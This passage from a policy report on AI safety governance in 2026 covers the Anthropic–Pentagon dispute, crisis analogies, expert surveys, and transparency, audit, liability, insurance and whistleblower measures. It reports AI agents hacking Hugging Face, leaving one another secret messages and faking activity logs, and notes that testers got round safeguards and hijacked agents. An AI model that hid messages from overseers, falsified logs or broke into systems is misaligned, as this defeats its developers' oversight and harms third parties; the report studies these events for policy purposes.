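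Anthropic warned that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The California ruling has prevented much of that loss, and the appeals court pointed to signs that the refusal had won Anthropic customers. Still, another company considering a similar limit now knows it could lose more than the contract. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

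### The June directive and the confidential reviews

In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to adopt AI faster, buy from several suppliers and ensure their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". It also requires them to prevent companies from disabling, weakening or modifying, without prior approval, any AI system that the armed forces depend on.

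That last rule addresses the department's fear about Anthropic, and there is a good argument for it, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle. But it could also delay a safety measure. If a developer discovered that a model in military use was deceiving its operators, the developer would need permission to repair or withdraw it. The risk would depend largely on whether an official could give that permission within an hour or only after weeks of review.

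The memorandum replaced one that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden's came with a list of forbidden uses, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The White House fact sheet on the new memorandum did not mention that list, but promised that national security agencies would never use AI for "unlawful surveillance". That leaves open the lawful mass surveillance that worried Anthropic. Trump also ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the new wording will show whether the government has loosened its own limits.

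Concern about security can also lead to more testing. On 2 June, Trump ordered voluntary reviews that give the government early access to new frontier models. The order's stated aims included stronger cybersecurity. An administration that disliked AI regulation therefore accepted one of the main ideas behind it, that someone outside the company should examine a powerful model before its public release.

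The government kept the terms of these reviews confidential. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish them. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argued that the government could use the reviews to restrict public access to a model, and that sharing the terms only with the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture. Congress was trying to write its own rules without having seen the administration's.

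Some secrecy makes sense. If the government published its exact tests, companies could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses to look for. ARI and the other groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some details. But officials could safely tell the public which dangers the reviewers look for and what happens when they find one. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a failed review would delay a release.

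### From safety to security

Britain and the United States changed the purpose of their AI testing bodies in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

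Both governments made these changes largely because of political priorities and competition over AI. Neither was reacting to a sudden emergency, so the changes are weak evidence about how crises affect AI safety rules.

The work has also changed less than the names. The British institute still tests whether models can help with weapons or hacking, whether users can get around their safeguards, and whether the models might escape human control. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this took far longer with some newer models. The American centre tests models for dangerous skills in biology and hacking under voluntary agreements with companies. It also examines Chinese models, and in September 2025 it found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were much easier to hijack than agents built on leading American models.

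This work still covers much of AI safety. A focus on security tends to preserve tests for what criminals or foreign enemies could do with AI. It gives officials much less reason to accept limits on their own government's use of it, which were the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

### When a crisis led to rules

The usual example for the second hypothesis is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for 13 days. Communication was dangerously slow. One letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took the Americans about 12 hours to receive and decode.

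In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August, a little over nine months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

When the crisis came, the three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the public was already alarmed about radioactive fallout. The main dispute was over inspections on each other's territory. The negotiators avoided it by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not end the arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more tests underground than they had in the atmosphere.

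The earlier Berlin crisis of 1961 had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union and the United States had both voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during the crisis, and the United States followed within weeks. Both countries also carried out tests during the Cuban crisis itself. This fits the idea that safeguards weaken during a crisis and that new rules become possible afterwards, when leaders still remember the danger but have time to negotiate.

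### The talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. These weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

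*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, 2026) reports that a majority favoured a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology were reluctant. A treaty without those countries would not cover many of the weapons it is meant to control.

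The comparison with 1963 fails because the Geneva decision followed 13 years of discussion there, not a shared scare. The two processes also had different rules. Three governments wrote the test ban, and France and China could not stop it by refusing to sign, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

Checking compliance would also be much harder. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect, but a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a person steers, and a software update could turn one into the other. And neither superpower lost a battle by giving up atmospheric tests, whereas an army at war may think that autonomous drones would help it immediately.

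Russia, the United States and Israel already opposed negotiating a treaty in 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so current wars don't fully explain the weak result. Russia resisted a stronger text while fighting in Ukraine, but the war may only have hardened its earlier position.

The closest AI counterpart to the hotline is the incident channel between the United States and China, which followed the summer's break-ins by AI models. The timing fits the second hypothesis, but neither government has said the break-ins prompted the channel.

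### Which hypothesis fits better

The first hypothesis fits better during a crisis. The Berlin confrontation ended a pause in nuclear testing, and a war helped the Pentagon drop a supplier that insisted on limits. The second fits the months after the Cuban crisis, when negotiators already had a partly finished treaty and could check each other's compliance.

What leaders fear may matter as much as the timing. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments feared a nuclear war that neither could win, so each had a reason to want limits on both sides. In the dispute with Anthropic, officials feared that their own forces would be unable to use a weapon or a source of intelligence, so they seemed to see a limit on AI as part of the threat. If this is right, a serious AI accident that frightened several governments would be more likely to lead to safety rules than a war in which AI seemed to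 offer an advantage.

That is a guess based on three crises, two of them more than 60 years old and about a different technology. The third involves AI, but it is a contract dispute that is still in court.

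## Which remedies do experts think feasible, and what have those tried achieved?

Many foreign policy experts also expect an AI accident to advance common rules more than a conflict would. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, surveyed its members and partner institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 70% thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035, while 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. The survey closed five weeks before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

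An accident may make governments willing to act, but they still have to choose a measure. Three other surveys asked experts about particular ones.

### What the experts said

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a Delphi study of American experts run by researchers at RAND. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report a similar study they ran in Europe to bring out disagreements rather than reach a consensus. In a separate survey, 76 specialists rated ways to reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI.

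| Survey | When | Who answered | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | January–February 2025 | 24 US experts in AI technology and policy | 11 categories of legal and policy measures, over three rounds |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Mid-2024 | 29 European officials, academics and think-tank staff, with at most three people from industry | EU policy options, over two rounds |
| Survey of 76 specialists | 2024 | Experts in fields such as AI safety, infrastructure and democracy | 27 measures against four kinds of risk |
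| CFR | April–June 2026 | 362 people, mostly based in North America | The state of AI and its governance in 2035 |

The RAND panel was not very optimistic about any of the 11 categories. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. The panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest starting with steps that do not need federal action, such as legal safe harbours, which protect outside researchers from lawsuits when they test a model in good faith.

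The 76 specialists were much more positive. They judged many measures both effective and technically feasible, with outside audits before release among their favourites. The two results are compatible because an audit is technically feasible if somebody competent could carry it out, while the RAND panel also had to consider whether anyone would adopt it. The main obstacle to audits in early 2025 therefore seems to have been political.

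The RAND panel became more sceptical about most categories as the rounds went on. Reading one another's objections may have made participants less hopeful, and the news may have too. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and on 11 February Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry.

The Europeans had less faith in voluntary measures. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, and one wrote that competition made it "wholly unsuitable". Few participants came from industry, so the study may have missed the best case for self-regulation. Two-thirds rated adequate resources for enforcement as very important to keeping the AI Act useful, a larger share than for any feature of the law's design. They were also pessimistic about what they most wanted. In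 the first round, 86% thought strong global governance by 2030 was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely.

Americans and Europeans agreed that governments are falling behind. In Europe, 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. In the CFR survey, only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace. But none of these samples represents experts in general. In a panel of 24, each person accounts for about four percentage points, and 41% of the CFR respondents who gave their age were at least 65.

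Part of the RAND result is now out of date. In July 2026, 17 months after the study ended, Illinois made audits mandatory for large frontier developers. The case for voluntary standards, which the panel preferred, also looks weaker since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. But the panel has been right so far about Congress, and Romanosky and colleagues were right to expect more from the states.

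The CFR respondents' view of accidents has some support, since three federal bills that include powers to block dangerous models followed the summer's break-ins. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, a shorter summary by Brandt and Segal, calls an accident the most likely trigger for change. The survey answers don't fully support that claim, because respondents judged what an accident would lead to, not how likely one was. They expected a binding treaty to have much the same effect.

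### Transparency duties

Transparency laws make companies publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, similar to the Collingridge dilemma. Under SB 53, companies supply evidence and officials check it, so that lawmakers can write a better law next time. Transparency addresses the gap between AI development and rule-making. A legislature has to decide what companies must report, and an agency needs staff who can understand the reports.

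Anthropic released a compliance framework in December 2025 and OpenAI released one in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. Each company also keeps a voluntary safety policy, which it can revise at any time.

A published framework lets outsiders accuse a company of breaking it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The watchdog said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

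Incident reporting has a worse record. At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the hack might not have met it. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, three of which require actual harm such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

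A company has to file a detailed report only if an incident met those conditions, but officials would often need that report to judge whether it did. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. The investigators found this because OpenAI gave them access, which the law did not require.

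Companies also have a reason to stay silent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a developer may rationally break rules on disclosing training data if complying would expose it to a lawsuit that costs more than the penalty. The same could apply to reporting accidents. If a report would help victims win $50 million, a $1 million fine for not reporting is cheaper, unless the accident comes to light anyway.

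The best evidence that frameworks change companies' behavior is an announcement OpenAI made in August. It said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI set that threshold itself, and it might have paused the work anyway after the summer's hack.

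The reporting rules would be fairly easy to improve. Arnold and Llerena propose making companies report surprising events that reveal advanced skill in hacking or biology, or a failure of security, even if nobody is hurt. They would also let an agency investigate and update the list of reportable events. For models that companies use only internally, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office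 in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with the recommendations.

### Outside audits

Competition gives companies an incentive to skip precautions that customers and rivals cannot see. An outside auditor can check whether a company has taken these precautions, provided the auditor has access and does not depend on the company's goodwill.

Legislators have struggled to enact mandatory audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them. A July 2025 version of SB 53 included annual audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law did not. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

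Illinois kept its audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, despite objections from trade groups including NetChoice that there were no certified auditors, methods or agreed safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The audits start in January 2028, which gives auditors some time to prepare, but several generations of AI models will appear before then.

Under Illinois's AI safety law, a developer hires an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must explain every failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek the same fines as in New York, but a bad audit does not by itself stop a company from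 using or selling a model.

The auditor also checks whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The NYU Stern Center warns that some companies' commitments are too vague to audit, such as a statement that they "may" ask outside experts for advice, which holds whether or not they ask.

California's new law SB 813 will set up a voluntary scheme of independent verification organisations from 1 January 2027. According to the California State Senate, these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. Newsom's November recommendations would make independent testing mandatory at every stage from training to release.

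The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows that a company can limit what investigators learn by setting the terms of access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They still learned a lot, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but they could not determine what OpenAI knew and when, which matters most for judging the company.

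The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks of their work. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system reported more honestly, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

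An AI model is much harder to measure than chimney smoke, so the effect may be smaller. Still, Illinois has adopted the kind of payment that worked badly in Gujarat. The state could change this without a large budget. The law already lets it charge large developers fees to cover its own costs, and it could collect the auditors' pay the same way and assign the auditors itself.

### Liability

Liability directly addresses the externality in frontier AI by making companies pay for the harm they do to others. Courts can apply existing law without waiting for a regulator, though legislatures can make claims easier or harder to win.

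Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets can spend $500 million to cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do $80 billion of damage and the company would have to pay for all of it, the precaution saves the company an expected $800 million, so it is worth buying. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, the saving would fall to $400 million and the company would do better to take the risk.

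Now suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of damage. Cutting the chance by one percentage point saves society an expected $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than its $100 billion, so it saves only $1 billion. It would therefore refuse a $3 billion precaution, even though society would gain more than three times that amount. Liability works well for accidents a company could pay for and progressively worse for larger ones.

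*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report published by LawAI, recommends wider use of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, to deal with uninsurable catastrophic risks. A court could use them to charge a company for a disaster that nearly happened. Suppose one in every 10,000 break-ins by AI agents would lead to a trillion-dollar accident, and the company could never pay $900 billion of that. For each break-in, the court would add a ten-thousandth of the shortfall, $90 million, to the damages while the company still had money. But no court could tell whether the true probability was one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, and at one in 10 million the right charge would be only $90,000.

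Prosecutors and private groups have begun to test existing law. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public (Fortune, 2026). After the Hugging Face hack, a coalition of state attorneys general said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI could afford to pay for the harms involved in these cases.

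The evidence that liability makes frontier companies more careful is indirect. One sign is that the industry lobbies over liability, presumably because companies expect it to cost them money. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost liability provisions on its way through the legislature. Companies facing liability might make their models safer, but they might also just hire more lawyers or write down less about the risks they find.

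### Insurance

An insurer can give a company a reason to prevent accidents by charging more for risky behaviour or refusing cover until security improves. Insurance addresses the same externality as liability, and could do so even for damage exceeding the company's assets if the law required enough cover. In the example above, a company with $300 billion of compulsory insurance could save up to $3 billion in premiums by halving the risk, just enough to pay for the more expensive precaution.

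No insurer could write that policy today. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together held less than $1 trillion of capital in 2025, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from.

Insurers have so far been willing to cover small AI failures but wary of large or unfamiliar ones. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover businesses against losses from malfunctioning AI tools, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. That November the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude liability for AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to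 ordinary business policies. Anthropic has likewise warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a disaster.

Insurance exclusions leave companies to bear losses they may have assumed somebody else would pay. This does not make anyone safer by itself, but a business that uses AI might then demand better evidence of safety from the developer. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* lists market incentives of this general kind among the steps businesses can take without waiting for government.

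Nuclear power offers the best evidence that shared insurance can change conduct. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them must contribute. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the operators' own insurance company takes its findings into account. One of the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Nuclear safety did improve, but government regulation became stricter at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the insurance contributed. The law also caps the operators' total payments, which leaves the public to cover the rest in the worst accidents.

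### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a risk before any auditor or official does. They can tell the public which precautions their company has skipped because of competition, but they may lose their jobs and shares if they do. Legislatures can reduce these losses, and companies can do so sooner by changing their contracts.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish "covered employees" who report a substantial danger to public safety. According to Latham & Watkins, these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who noticed a model faking its logs while training it to write software might therefore have no protection under this law. Illinois also protects only covered employees,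 but it bans contracts that stop them from reporting violations and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Contracts matter because people often speak only after they leave. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released former employees from the agreements. This is good evidence that publicity can change a company's conduct, though OpenAI gave up little by changing.

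Research on fraud suggests that employees can be an important source of warnings. The economist Alexander Dyck and colleagues studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator. However, fraud is easier to recognise than a dangerous model, and an employee who is worried about a model may be wrong. Protecting employees who raise concerns therefore works best where an agency or auditor can investigate their reports.

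### Public opinion

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a March 2026 poll that Brandt and Segal cite, 74% said the government was not doing enough. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development.

Public opinion can weaken two obstacles, industry lobbying and the fear of losing to China, because politicians who give in to either can lose votes. But this does not happen automatically. The House passed its ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, just after Gallup finished its interviews. People who tell a pollster they support a rule may not care enough about it to let it decide their vote.

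For years, some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to create enough public pressure for action, as Fortune (2026) reported after the Hugging Face hack. Some powerful people and companies have since changed their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and now wants a stricter SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but his November recommendations include both and would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Public concern, the break-ins and worries inside the companies probably all contributed, but nobody can separate their effects.

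In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the dangers behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". After the hack, most of them did not want to discuss the letter with Mission Local, but Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna does now want a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blames for the incident.
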